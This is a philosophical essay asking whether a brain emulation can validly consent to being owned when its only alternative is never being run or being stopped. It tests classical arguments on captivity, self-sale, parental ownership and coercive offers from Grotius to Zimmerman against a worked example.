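# Consent to Ownership as the Price of Being Run: Brain Emulations and Agreements on Which Existence Depends

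## An agreement whose only alternative is never being run

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as the person with that brain would. Nobody has yet made one of a human. If someone does, the result may be a person whom others can start, pause, copy and delete, and whom they may want to own. Ownership here means that someone else controls the emulation's actions, earnings and continued running, and that the emulation has no right to leave.

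Suppose a would-be owner will never run an emulation unless it agrees to be owned. Is such an agreement valid, and does it justify the ownership? Early modern jurists discussed a similar bargain, in which a captive accepts servitude in exchange for life. But the captive was already alive and could refuse, and much of the difficulty here arises because an emulation that has never been run cannot.

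### What an emulation is

Anders Sandberg, whom Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, credits with pioneering the ethics of brain emulation, describes the method as scanning the structure of one brain in detail, writing a software model of its physiology, and running the model on suitable hardware. If the model is faithful enough, its internal causal structure will be essentially the same as the original brain's. The human whose brain was scanned is the source person, and each running instance is a copy.

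Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it merely matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation if it produces them by the same internal workings. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. It would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. So when an emulation agrees to a contract, its agreement has the same kind of causes as the source person's would have had.

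A human emulation is still far off. Mapping a brain down to its synapses, the junctions between neurons, means fixing it chemically after death and slicing it. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest human sample mapped this way is about one cubic millimeter, or 0.00007% of the brain, and reviewers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Work on small animals is further along. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. Hobbyists soon had it playing video games, but Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that nobody has uploaded a fly, since the map gives the number of connections between neurons but not their exact strength or delay. Researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion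 neurons, the human number, in 2024, but Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, points out that they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. Forecasts vary widely. In May 2026, the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* put full fly and zebrafish emulations three to eight years away and a human one probably a few decades away. When Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024, the median guess for a human emulation was around 2125, with about a 40% chance that the structure of a preserved brain would be enough to work from at all. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, allow that it may take decades, "if ever", but add that AI could speed up the research.

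The ethical question depends on assumptions that scanning a brain cannot verify. *Replication Ethics* (Kent 2019) makes three: that emulations work, that they are conscious, and that an emulation keeps the personal identity of the source person, even when several run at once. Kent doubts all three. A finite list of features might not capture everything that matters in a brain. Consciousness might depend on a brain's material as well as its organization. And science might discover new facts about identity, much as genetics revealed a fact about fatherhood that earlier societies could not have known.

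Like Kent, we assume that emulations work and are conscious. We also assume that an emulation has the moral status of the person it resembles. Without consciousness there would presumably be nobody to wrong. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that even if we doubt that emulated people feel or deserve rights, "it is better to assume they do." But we have to leave open Kent's assumption about identity, because whether an emulation is the source person or someone new with the same memories bears directly on whose agreement counts.

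### Nora

A firm has a scan from which it can start an emulation called Nora. Starting her costs $7,300 and running her costs $60 a day. Her work earns $100 a day. The firm will run her only if it owns her. Her life would be worth living, in the sense that she would have no reason to wish it had never begun.

Nora earns $40 a day more than she costs to run, so the firm recovers its $7,300 after 182.5 days, about half a year, and then clears $14,600 a year for as long as it keeps her running. Under a different agreement, Nora could repay the whole starting cost out of her surplus in six months and then go free. The firm could therefore recover its outlay without owning her. It insists on ownership because it wants the money that comes after, and perhaps the control.

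A firm in this position could also run more than one Nora. Bradley and Saad expect emulations to take far more computation to develop than to run, which would let their makers profit by selling copies' labor at scale. At these figures, a thousand Noras would bring in $40,000 a day above their running costs.

Owning an emulation also gives the owner more control than owning a human body did. Sandberg, quoted by Chomanski, notes that anyone with access to the system can erase or change an emulation's software and data, including its mental states, and can copy it without its knowledge. Chomanski borrows a definition of vulnerability from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, on which one party is vulnerable to another if it lacks something it needs to flourish, can get it only from the other, and the other may withhold it at will. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, so having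 more suppliers, or suppliers with less discretion, would make the dependent party less vulnerable. Nora needs computing time to exist, only the firm supplies it, and she can't look for another supplier because she has no right to leave.

### Who could agree, and when

The source person might agree before the scan. The only known way to map a brain in the necessary detail destroys it, so she would have to agree while alive to terms for a copy that would start after her death. If she refuses and the firm respects her refusal, Nora never runs. Her agreement is awkward because the firm would own the copy, which is not obviously her. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 22 people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival. They rated emulation the method most likely to arrive first but split on whether it would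 count as revival. A source person who thinks it does will believe she is selling her own future labor, while one who thinks it doesn't will believe she is signing for someone else. In either case, it is disputed whether her signature could bind a copy.

Alternatively, the firm starts Nora first, explains the terms, and stops her if she refuses. The person who agrees is then certainly the person the firm will own. But refusing puts her in a quite different situation from the source person's, because she is already running.

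The firm might also restart a saved Nora on terms she accepted earlier. Suppose that after she has been running for a year, the firm proposes to pause her, store her state, and start her again later as its property. She accepts, and the firm does so. Depending on the details, refusing might have meant carrying on as before or staying in storage indefinitely. It also matters which saved state the firm uses, because the restarted Nora will remember agreeing only if that state was saved after she agreed. If the firm uses an older file, the copy that wakes won't remember any agreement, and somebody will have to tell her that she made one.

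### Only someone who exists can refuse

Nora never faces a choice between ownership and never being run. Before the firm starts her, she doesn't exist and so can't refuse. Chomanski makes this point about creating emulations in general, writing that before its creation an emulation is "not able to either accept or reject being created." Once Nora is running she can refuse, but she has already been run, so her alternative to ownership is being stopped. The firm does face the choice between owning her and never running her, and perhaps the source person does too.

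The firm might respond by appealing to hypothetical consent, the consent Nora would have given if it had been possible to ask her. The obvious way to find out what she would say is to start her and ask, but then she exists and can refuse. If the firm instead predicts her answer from what it knows of the source person's character, the prediction may be very good, but Nora still has not agreed to anything.

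A firm that leaves a scan in storage and never runs it has let nobody down, but a firm that starts Nora, reads her the terms and stops her because she won't sign has done something to a person, even if she ran for less than a minute. Nora would wake with the source person's memories and plans and would believe she had a future. Given the assumption about moral status, a short life so far is no better excuse for ending hers than it would be for ending a human's. Sandberg draws this parallel explicitly in a passage quoted by the bioethics site BioEdge, arguing that if ethics forbids us to pull the plug on a biological human, it forbids us to do the same to that human's emulation.

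A middle course would be to pause Nora and keep the file. According to a Live Science report on Sandberg's worries about damaged early emulations, it is uncertain whether researchers could permissibly store one while they tried to make a better version. For Nora, much would depend on whether anyone meant to start her again, because a permanent pause would leave her no better off than deletion.

All this affects the baseline, the situation used to judge whether a proposal makes someone better or worse off. The firm's terms may look generous compared with never running, but they look like a threat compared with continuing to run without an owner. Which comparison is right is a central issue in the philosophical debate about coercion.

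### Validity, proposal and creation

Three questions about Nora are easy to run together:

- Is the agreement valid? That is, does it make permissible a kind of control that would otherwise wrong her?
- Does the firm act wrongly in proposing it?
- Was it wrong to create her?

These questions can have different answers. Suppose the firm starts Nora, gets her to agree while she is frightened, and the next morning cancels the contract and lets her keep her earnings. The agreement was probably void and the proposal probably wrong, but it would be strange to conclude that she should never have lived. Similarly, if a surgeon demands a dying patient's entire savings for a routine operation, the patient's consent to the operation may be valid even though the surgeon behaved badly in naming that price.

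On some views, we can decide whether creating someone is wrong without asking about consent. Chomanski imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a high chance at a decent life. However, a man named Balthasar would control a hidden device that could rewrite the child's personality or kill the child at the press of a button. If Balthasar declines the offer, the embryo never gets a human life. Chomanski holds that the genie may make the offer and Balthasar may accept it if they live in a world where everyone can be relied on to do what justice requires. In a world of selfish people who enjoy the suffering of others, both would act wrongly. The child agrees to nothing in either case, and the verdict depends on what the person holding the power is likely to do with it.

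Nora's case isn't quite either of these. The firm isn't sadistic, but it intends to use its power every day to keep her working and to keep the proceeds. It will probably argue in its defense that without ownership she would not exist, and that her life is worth living. That is a serious reply to the charge that creating her was wrong, and the difficulty of answering it is known as the non-identity problem. But it doesn't show that she agreed, or that her agreement was valid. Children also exist because of their parents' decisions, and nobody infers from this that they have consented to what their parents do to them.

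### What makes consent valid

To consent is to give another person permission to do something that would otherwise wrong you. Without the patient's consent, surgery would be an assault. Consent often works as a waiver, in which the patient gives up a right against being cut so that the surgeon doesn't violate it by operating. Most people who write about consent, in medical ethics and well beyond it, hold that it is valid only if the person is competent to give it, has the relevant information, and gives it voluntarily.

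Competence is the ability to understand a proposal, weigh it and reach a decision. Ordinary adults generally have it, but a newly started emulation may not. Bradley and Saad describe a fictional company that builds Emma, an emulation, from thousands of people's scans. She is incoherent at first, then goes through something like dreaming or psychosis, and thinks clearly only after a very long adjustment. Nora comes from a single brain, so she might think more clearly from the start. Still, Sandberg warns in Live Science that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations. If a firm demands an answer in Nora's first minutes, it is asking her when her competence is most in doubt.

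The information condition requires whoever agrees to know the important features of what she is agreeing to. The source person can read the contract but has never lived as an emulation. A running Nora has begun to find out what that is like, but she depends on the firm for nearly everything else she knows about her situation. In Bradley and Saad's story, for example, Emma's makers secretly test her in virtual surroundings. A Nora who agreed before going into storage may have understood the terms completely without knowing what sort of world she would wake up in or how many other copies would be running.

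Voluntariness is the hardest to define. At a minimum, the decision has to be the person's own and not the product of force or manipulation. The firm could manipulate an emulation like Nora very directly, by adjusting her mental states until she said yes, and the decision would then be the firm's. Permanence adds a complication, since a patient can usually withdraw consent before an operation, while Nora would be consenting once to an arrangement she could never leave.

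Chomanski observes that airline passengers also depend on others for their survival, and that this is unobjectionable partly because they chose to fly. They could have stayed at home, but Nora, once running, has no comparable alternative. That can't by itself void her agreement, because a patient who will die without surgery has no tolerable alternative either, and we regard the patient's consent as valid. But the surgeon did not cause the patient's disease, whereas the firm asking for Nora's agreement will itself stop her if she refuses.

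## Servitude in exchange for life, from Grotius to Mill

A conqueror who offers a captive servitude instead of death resembles Nora's firm in one respect, because he offers to remove a danger that he himself poses. Philosophers and jurists argued about this offer for more than two centuries, often to settle another question, such as why subjects must obey a king. Several also asked whether a child owes obedience in return for its life, which is closer to Nora's case.

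### Sparing a captive

The idea that slaves owe their masters their lives is at least as old as Roman law. Justinian's *Institutes*, a legal textbook of 533, says in *Book I. Of Persons* that slaves are called *servi* because generals preserved their captives by selling them instead of killing them. It doesn't suggest that the captives agreed to this. It also says that slavery is contrary to natural right and rests only on the law of nations, the rules that all peoples supposedly share. Besides capture, it lists two ways into slavery. A free person over twenty might allow his own sale to share the price, and the child of a slave mother was a slave from birth. Nora's case is closest to that of the child, who was not asked to consent.

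The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius traced rights over persons to parenthood, consent or crime in *On the original acquisition of rights over persons*, a chapter of *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625). Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who attacked Grotius in *Slavery*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), attributes two arguments for servitude to him. The first is that a person can give up his liberty to a master, so a whole people can do the same for a king. The second is that a victor in war has a right to kill the vanquished, who can therefore give up his liberty in exchange for his life, and that this bargain is all the more legitimate because both sides gain.

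Nora's firm could make the second argument almost unchanged. But the captive gains only in comparison with being killed, and that is the right comparison only if the victor is permitted to kill the captive. The argument also assumes that the captive is already alive, so it could apply to Nora only while she is running, and only if the firm is permitted to stop her.

### Hobbes on frightened promises

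Thomas Hobbes gave a much fuller defense of such bargains in *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, chapter 20 of *Leviathan* (1651). He first answers the objection that a promise made in fear of death is void. He replies that people who set up a sovereign by agreement do it because they fear one another, and people who submit to a conqueror do it because they fear him. He concludes that if fear voided covenants, nobody in any state would have a duty to obey.

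This reply persuades only those who think that political duties come from covenants. Hobbes also makes an exception. Once a state exists, he says, a promise extorted by threats doesn't bind if the thing promised is against the law, because the promiser had no right to what he promised, not because he was afraid. So in a country that forbids owning persons, Nora's promise wouldn't bind her even on Hobbes's view.

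From there, Hobbes gets to the master's rights as follows:

1. To avoid immediate death, the vanquished promises, in words or by other clear signs, that the victor may use his life and body at pleasure, as long as the victor leaves him alive and unchained.
2. This covenant gives the victor his right. The victory alone doesn't, and a captive in chains has "no obligation at all" and may justly break out and kill his master.
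3. Once bound, the servant has authorized everything the master does. The master owns his labor, his goods and his children, and if the master kills him for disobedience, he can't complain of injury.

Whether this binds Nora depends on the second step. A servant owes service because the victor leaves him physically free and relies on his promise not to run away. A firm that keeps Nora on its own machines and can pause, edit or delete her at will isn't relying on her promise, so by Hobbes's test she is a prisoner in chains and owes it nothing. Hobbes would probably count her as bound if the firm gave up some of that control by letting her work on networks she could escape through, and she promised to come back.

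Hobbes treats children in a similar way. Parents acquire dominion, a right to command, through the child's consent, not by begetting it. The consent may be express or shown by "other sufficient arguments declared". Where there are no marriage laws, an infant is first in its mother's power, and she may feed it or abandon it. The child owes its life, and therefore its obedience, to whoever feeds it, whether that is its mother or a stranger who takes it in after she abandons it. Hobbes reasons that because people submit to others to stay alive, we should suppose that everyone promises obedience to the person "in whose power it is to save, or destroy him".

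Hobbes imagines the consent of a child who already exists and will die without food. This consent is hypothetical, since no infant has promised anything, and the firm might hope to rely on it too. But the mother gains her claim by feeding the child, not by bearing it. By the same reasoning, Nora owes the firm nothing for starting her. At most she owes it obedience for the computing time that keeps her running, and she would owe that obedience to another company if it took over the payments. Even this is doubtful, because Nora, unlike an infant, covers the cost with her work. She can also speak, and once a running Nora has refused, nobody can presume that she agrees.

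### What the victor has to sell

Rousseau denies that a victor has a right to kill his captives. He argues that war is a relation between states and that soldiers are enemies only while they bear arms, so once they surrender, nobody has a right to their lives. A victor who spares a captive in exchange for his liberty is therefore trading something that doesn't belong to him. Rousseau also says the argument from war is circular. A victor may kill an enemy only when he cannot enslave him, so he can't derive a right to enslave from a right to kill. Even if there were a right to kill, a captive who submitted would be obliged to obey only as far as he was forced to. The victor has done him no favor, because enslaving him also destroys him, but in a way that benefits the victor.

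This is a strong reply to a firm that threatens to stop a running Nora. The firm has no right to end her life because she won't sign, so it can't demand ownership of her in return for not ending it. But a captive would go on living if everyone left him alone, while Nora needs computing time, so the firm may say, as the conqueror could not, that it is only declining to pay for more. That might be a good answer if Nora couldn't earn enough to cover the computing, but she could pay for it herself.

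Rousseau's objection works only if Nora already has a life to lose. It doesn't help her if the firm has never run her scan, because a firm that leaves a scan in storage withholds only what it owns.

### Whether anyone can sell herself

Suppose nobody threatens Nora. She has been running for a year, understands the contract, and wants to sign it. John Locke, Rousseau, Immanuel Kant and John Stuart Mill all denied that a person can sell herself into slavery. Their objections are to the terms of the contract and don't depend on how she came to exist, so they apply to Nora as soon as she is able to sign one.

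In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), Locke defines slavery as subjection to another's absolute, arbitrary power, which includes the power to kill at will. He argues that people cannot sell themselves into slavery, because nobody can give away more power than he has and nobody has the power to take his own life. The weak point is the claim about suicide, which rests on Locke's belief that our lives belong to God. Someone who thinks people may end their own lives needs another reason for calling the sale void.

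Locke also distinguishes slavery from what he calls drudgery, and that distinction doesn't depend on the claim about suicide. He admits that some ancient Jews sold themselves, but their masters could not kill them and had to free them after a fixed time, or immediately if the master destroyed an eye or a tooth. Nora's firm wants control of her continued running and gives her no right to leave, so the agreement would make her a slave in Locke's sense. If the firm gave up the power to stop or alter her and released her after the six months she needs to repay her starting cost, she would be a drudge, and Locke's argument against slavery wouldn't forbid the agreement.

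Locke lets a master hold absolute power in one case. Someone who commits an act deserving death forfeits his life, and his captor may put off killing him and use his labor instead. According to Locke, this does the captive no injury, because whenever slavery becomes worse than death he can resist and bring on his death. Nora has committed no crime, and she cannot count on escaping through death, because a firm that stops her for resisting can restart her from a saved file.

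Rousseau complains that the slave gets nothing for his liberty. Everything he has belongs to his master, including any right he might claim against him, so the master can't owe him anything. The firm will say that Nora gets her life, but if it owns her, it may stop her the day after she signs, and she will have no ground for complaint. Even if it promises her fifty years, the promise is worth very little unless she can hold the firm to it, and if she can, she has a right against the firm and it doesn't own her completely.

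Kant makes a related argument in the *Doctrine of Right* (1797). A contract to give up all one's freedom cancels itself, because whoever made it would cease to be a person and so would have no duties, including the duty to keep the contract. Kant lets servants bind themselves, but only for a definite period, and he denies that a master is the sole judge of whether he is abusing them. However, his argument defeats only a total surrender, so the firm might get around it by drafting a contract that left Nora one or two small rights.

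Mill's argument in *On Liberty* (1859) is harder to get around. He says we normally leave people to their own choices partly because a voluntary choice is evidence that the chooser finds the result desirable, or at least endurable. Someone who sells himself as a slave gives up all later choices. After that he stays because he must, so his staying is no longer evidence that he finds slavery endurable. Mill concludes that respect for liberty, which would be our reason to honor the sale, can't require that he be "free not to be free".

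By this reasoning, Nora's signature is decent evidence of what she prefers on the day she signs, but much weaker evidence of what she will prefer in her tenth year of ownership, when she may want to leave and can't. A right to leave would fix that, but small concessions in the contract wouldn't. Mill suspects that people should perhaps have some liberty to withdraw from every contract that isn't about money. He also reports Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts for personal services should never bind anyone beyond a limited time. He concedes that the necessities of life constantly make people accept limits on their freedom, and the firm could say that Nora is in that position. But Mill means people who give up some of their freedom, and Nora would give up all of hers.

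The source person might sign instead, before the scan. Rousseau says that even if a man could sell himself, he couldn't sell his children, because they are born free and no one else has the right to dispose of their liberty. Until they are old enough to decide, a father may agree to conditions for their preservation and well-being, but he may not give them away irrevocably. If Nora is someone new, the source person is in roughly the father's position, and can arrange for Nora's care but can't make her anyone's property. If Nora is the source person, the signer is selling herself, and the objections to self-sale apply.

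### Whether makers own what they make

The firm could also drop the contract and claim to own Nora because it made her. This argument doesn't require a captive or a promise, so it would apply from the moment she starts running.

Its early modern version concerned fathers. Sir Robert Filmer, a defender of absolute monarchy, held that everyone is born subject to his father, and Locke devoted much of the First Treatise to refuting him. The best argument Locke had heard for Filmer's view was that fathers have power over their children's lives because they gave them life. Locke gives several replies, some of which work better for Nora than others.

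Locke first argues that a person who gives something doesn't always keep a right to take it back. This argument doesn't require the recipient to have existed before the gift, so it protects Nora as well as it protects a child. He then denies that parents make their children, since they don't know how the parts work or when thought begins, and they can't repair the child when something goes wrong. In his view, only God makes people. He adds that anyone who really could frame a living creature and put a soul into it might have "some pretence to destroy his own workmanship". Nobody could do this in 1689, but an emulation firm comes closer to meeting his standard than any parent does, because it assembles Nora deliberately and may be able to repair some faults. However, it copied her from a brain, and it might manage to make her without understanding how she thinks.

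Locke also observes that most fathers think only of their present appetite and don't intend a child, but this argument doesn't apply to a firm that planned Nora's creation. He adds that even if begetting gave ownership, the father would have to share it with the mother, whose part is at least equal. By the same reasoning, the firm would have to share ownership of Nora with the source person, who supplied the whole pattern.

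Some of Filmer's allies argued from custom, noting that parents had often sold or abandoned their children. Locke answers by quoting a story from Garcilaso de la Vega's history of Peru, about men who fathered children on captive women so that they could fatten the children and eat them at about thirteen. If custom proved a right, it would prove a right to do that. The children would never have lived without their fathers' plan to eat them, but Locke doesn't consider whether this could excuse the fathers.

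In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick pointed out that Locke's theory of property seems to imply that parents own their children, since Locke held that people come to own things by mixing their labor with them. Locke tried to avoid this conclusion by arguing that parents don't understand how they make children and that God is the children's true maker. Desyllas (2025), in *A Critique of Nozick's Comments on Parental Obligations and Children's Rights*, sets out Nozick's objections. Hardly anyone fully understands the processes by which they make things, yet Locke lets people own the results. And if God is the true maker of children, then God is also the true maker of plants and animals, which Locke thinks people can own. Locke also couldn't say that human nature rules out ownership by a maker, because he believed that God owns us as our maker. Nozick thought that a follower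 of Locke would have to show either that people are not the kind of thing anyone can own or that the rule about making doesn't extend to them, but he didn't attempt this himself.

Susan Moller Okin turned the puzzle against Nozick in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989). His theory starts from the premise that people own themselves and therefore own what they produce. But people are also produced: a woman who has been given or has bought sperm makes a baby using only her body and its nourishment, so by Nozick's rule she owns the baby. Then nobody starts out owning themselves, which contradicts the theory's premise. Hicks (2020), in *On Okin's critique of libertarianism*, calls the conflict devastating if the argument is sound.

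Andersson (2007), in *An Alleged Contradiction in Nozick's Entitlement Theory*, replies that there is no contradiction if self-ownership begins only when someone can shape a life according to a plan. Mothers would own infants, which is repugnant but consistent, and the infants would later own themselves. She then strengthens Okin's argument. Both parents usually produce the child, and their title might last for the child's whole life, much as an employer keeps what an employee makes. In that case nobody would ever own himself. Andersson answers that infants are potential moral subjects and that this potential already entitles them to self-ownership, though the philosopher Michael Tooley doubts that anyone can define "potential" precisely enough for this.

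Nora doesn't need this solution. Unless she starts out badly confused, she can plan her life from the first day, so there is no infancy in which her maker could own her. The stronger version of the argument is more of a threat. The firm owned the file and the computer before she existed, and it may say that it still owned them after it switched her on. A. John Simmons, whom Andersson quotes, answers that labor can't create property in a being born to natural freedom. A rescuer doesn't come to own the accident victim he saves, and parents don't come to own the child they raise. The comparison with the rescuer is imperfect, since the accident victim was a person before anyone worked on him and Nora's file was not. But children aren't persons before conception either, and Simmons includes them, so he must mean that a person can't be property, whatever she was made from.

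On Andersson's reading, even Okin seems willing to accept that nobody can own a being with moral rights against its will. The firm therefore has to rely on the contract. If making Nora gave the firm ownership of her, it wouldn't need her signature, and if it didn't, the firm can't cite having made her to validate a signature that is otherwise void.

Nozick did consider a bargain made before its victim exists, in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). Desyllas quotes him as saying that a child whose parents wanted only a slave doesn't owe them acquiescence, even if a slave's life is better than nonexistence. Nor do children owe whatever they "would have conceded in bargaining before conception". This is almost exactly Nora's case, and his view supports her. Desyllas fairly complains that Nozick gives no argument for it.

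### What makers owe

Locke denied that parents make their children, but if parents don't cause a child to exist, it is hard to say why they in particular must look after it. Nozick also noticed this problem. In *What Is The Libertarian Theory of Parental Obligations?* (2025), Desyllas compares four theories, which treat parents as owners of their children, givers of charity, parties to a voluntary social contract, or people responsible for what they caused. Kant held an early version of the last view.

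In section 28 of the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant says that parents freely choose to bring a person into the world without that person's consent, and therefore owe it to the child to make it content with its condition as far as they can. They may not destroy the child as if it were their property, or leave it to chance. Once the child grows up, they have no legal claim to repayment for its upbringing and can only appeal to its gratitude.

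Kant's account reverses the argument from debt. The duty arises from creating someone who couldn't agree to it, so the victim need not have existed before the act. If he is right, the firm owes Nora a tolerable start in life and can't charge her for the cost of starting her. The firm might object that the source person consented to the scan. But that counts as Nora's consent only if the two are the same person, and even then consenting to exist isn't consenting to an owner.

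A more general objection is that if creating people without their consent leaves us owing them something, perhaps we shouldn't create them at all. *Kant's Justification of Parental Duties* (2016) interprets parents' duty to their children as an attempt to compensate for the guilt of having brought into existence a person who needs happiness. On that reading, Kant's remarks imply a case against having children, which he avoids only by appealing to the purposes of nature. But people can owe something for what they have caused without having done wrong, just as someone who invites a guest to a remote house owes the guest dinner.

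Mill thinks that creating someone can wrong the person created. He calls it "a crime against that being" to bestow a life on someone who won't have "at least the ordinary chances of a desirable existence". The being need not have existed beforehand, and nobody need have made a bargain with it. Mill thinks having children can also wrong other workers. In an overpopulated country, people who have more than a very few children drive down wages by adding competitors, and he thinks the state may restrict marriage to prevent this. He was thinking of families, but a firm could drive down wages in the same way by starting a thousand Noras in an afternoon.

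The firm argues that Nora's life is worth living, but by Mill's standard that may not be enough. A life can be worth living and still lack the ordinary chances of a desirable existence, especially if someone else owns it. Mill doesn't explain how creating Nora could be a crime against her if she would otherwise never have lived.

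## When an offer coerces: the debate from 1969

Suppose the firm has started Nora, read her the contract, and told her it will stop her if she refuses. She signs. Most philosophers who have written about coercion since 1969 would first ask whether the firm threatened her or made her an offer. Consent given under a threat is usually void, but consent to an offer is usually valid, even when the person who accepts badly needs what is offered.

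### Nozick on threats and offers

Nozick set the terms of this debate in his essay "Coercion" (1969). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, his conditions come, slightly simplified, to six. Put in terms of Nora, the firm coerces her into signing if and only if:

1. it aims to keep her from refusing;
2. it makes a claim to her;
3. the claim is that if she refuses, it will do something that makes refusing less desirable to her than signing;
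4. she finds the claim credible;
5. she doesn't refuse;
6. part of her reason is to make it less likely that the firm will do what it said.

All six conditions seem to hold. But an employer who pays only people who work might meet them too, since withholding pay makes refusing to work less attractive. So Nozick also needed a way to tell threats from offers.

Threats and offers both attach one outcome to accepting and another to refusing. A robber will hurt a passerby unless she hands over her valuables, and a travel agent will provide a vacation if a customer pays but not otherwise. The difference lies in how refusal compares with the baseline, or what normally happens. People can normally keep their valuables without getting hurt, so refusing the robber leaves the passerby below the baseline, and he is threatening her. Nobody normally gets a free vacation, so refusing the agent leaves the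 customer at the baseline. Accepting lifts her above it, so the agent is making an offer.

Nozick described the baseline as the normal or expected course of events, but "expected" can mean either what would probably happen otherwise (the predicted baseline) or what other people owe the recipient (the moral baseline). He imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning regardless of what the slave does. The owner then promises to skip the next beating if and only if the slave performs some task. This is an offer on the predicted baseline, because refusing just gets the slave his usual beating, but a threat on the moral baseline, because nobody should be beating or owning him.

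When the two baselines give different results, Nozick uses whichever the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the moral baseline, so his owner is threatening him. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, discusses another of Nozick's cases, in which a supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands a disagreeable task as well. If morality requires the supplier not to sell the drug at all, the addict has no moral claim to the old price. But he prefers the predicted baseline, on which he gets his dose for $20, so this is a threat too.

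Nora would prefer any baseline on which she keeps running without an owner. To show that it made her an offer under Nozick's rule, the firm must therefore show both that she would otherwise have stopped running and that stopping her would not have wronged her.

### What would otherwise have happened to Nora

Even the predicted baseline is hard to find. In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) describes a swimmer who is close to drowning in a large, seldom visited lake. A boat arrives, and its owner will rescue him only if he promises to pay $10,000 within three days. The owner is making a threat if the baseline is that he doesn't withhold the rescue, since the swimmer would then live, but an offer if the baseline is that the boat never came, since the swimmer would then drown anyway.

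Feinberg thinks the boat owner makes a threat, but he doesn't think we should always remove only the announced consequence. That method would also make the slave owner's proposal a threat, and he regards it as an offer because nobody can threaten a person with what was going to happen to him anyway. He instead judges proposals against general practice. People in boats normally rescue swimmers without charge, so the swimmer can expect a free rescue. If most boats on the lake belonged to pirates, the same words would be an offer. Feinberg likewise thinks that if captives can normally expect death, Hobbes's conqueror makes an offer when he spares one for a promise of allegiance.

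Each method gives a different result in Nora's case. If we remove only the stopping, she goes on running, so the firm has threatened her. We cannot yet judge the case by general practice, because nobody has run a human emulation. If companies came to stop every emulation that refused to sign, Nora could expect nothing better, so the firm's proposal would become an offer. This result is uncomfortable because the practice would count less as a threat as it became more common.

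The firm would prefer to compare Nora's situation with one in which it was never involved and so never started her. But the swimmer would still be in the lake without the boat, whereas there would be no Nora to be better or worse off if the firm had never been involved. And by the time she hears the terms, never being run is no longer one of her alternatives.

### Whether the firm may stop her

The moral baseline depends on whether the firm may stop running Nora, not on what other companies do. If the firm has to let her go on running, stopping her would leave her below the baseline, so the firm is threatening her. If it may stop her, stopping her would leave her at the baseline, so a contract that keeps her running is an offer, however harsh its terms.

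The firm can say that the machines belong to it and that nobody has to lend a stranger a computer forever. A landlord may evict a guest who has no lease, but usually can't evict someone who is able to pay if eviction will kill them. Nora can pay out of her earnings, and the firm started her knowing that she would depend on it.

Suppose instead that Nora earned only $50 a day, so that the firm lost $10 every day it ran her. A duty to run her indefinitely would then be much harder to defend, but the firm might still owe her something less, such as keeping her file safe and letting her look for someone else to run her. Deleting her would put her below even that lower baseline. So even if the firm needn't run her forever, it doesn't follow that it may delete her if she won't sign.

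At the original figures, I think the firm has no right to stop running her, so its proposal is a threat. Someone who thinks that owning the computer gives the firm that right will call the same proposal an offer. We disagree about the firm's rights, and the concept of coercion won't resolve that.

Zimmerman regards this as a defect of the moral baseline. Socialists and defenders of the free market have long argued about whether capitalists coerce workers, and both sides thought they were arguing about freedom. On a moral account, they would first have to settle whether capitalism is just, and Zimmerman asks, "at that point who would care?" Similarly, if we have to show that stopping Nora is wrong before we can say that the firm coerced her, the charge of coercion adds little to the case against the firm.

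### Zimmerman's island

Zimmerman therefore tries to explain coercion without relying on anyone's rights. He keeps the predicted baseline and concedes that the slave owner makes a genuine offer, but he thinks the offer both improves the slave's present prospects and coerces him into accepting. On his account, an offer is coercive if the recipient would strongly prefer a different, feasible starting point and the proposer prevents the recipient from having it.

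He illustrates this with two factory owners on an island. The first kidnaps a worker from the mainland, leaves him on the beach, and returns the next day to offer him a terrible job. The worker will starve if he refuses. The second owner had nothing to do with the kidnapping but finds the worker before the kidnapper returns and offers him an equally bad job. Either job is better for the worker than starving, and both owners exploit him, meaning that they take unfair advantage of him. But only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper keeps him from the better jobs on the mainland.

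Nora would much prefer to negotiate while running on someone else's machines, or on machines she rented herself. This is feasible if somebody will sell her computing time, at about the firm's cost, on machines that can run her file. The firm seems to prevent this if it holds the only copy of her file and blocks her from sending herself elsewhere.

The firm might object that it never took Nora away from a mainland, since she didn't live anywhere before it started her. But Zimmerman doesn't require the proposer to have removed the victim from a better position. A slave owner who bought a slave from someone else still coerces the slave by keeping him from getting free. The firm also can't argue that letting Nora go is infeasible because it would cost $14,600 a year. Zimmerman counts the proposer's costs against feasibility only when the proposer is merely declining to help. When he is actively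 keeping the other person out of a better position, his costs don't matter, just as the price of a slave doesn't make it impossible to free him.

The firm's better reply is that it is only declining to help. Zimmerman is inclined to say that a man coerces an infected patient if he quietly buys up all the penicillin and then charges the patient an outrageous price. If the man charges the same price after an accident destroys everyone else's supply, he only exploits the patient. A firm looks more like the exploiter if it has the only file because it paid for the only scan, and like the coercer if it bought up or destroyed other copies.

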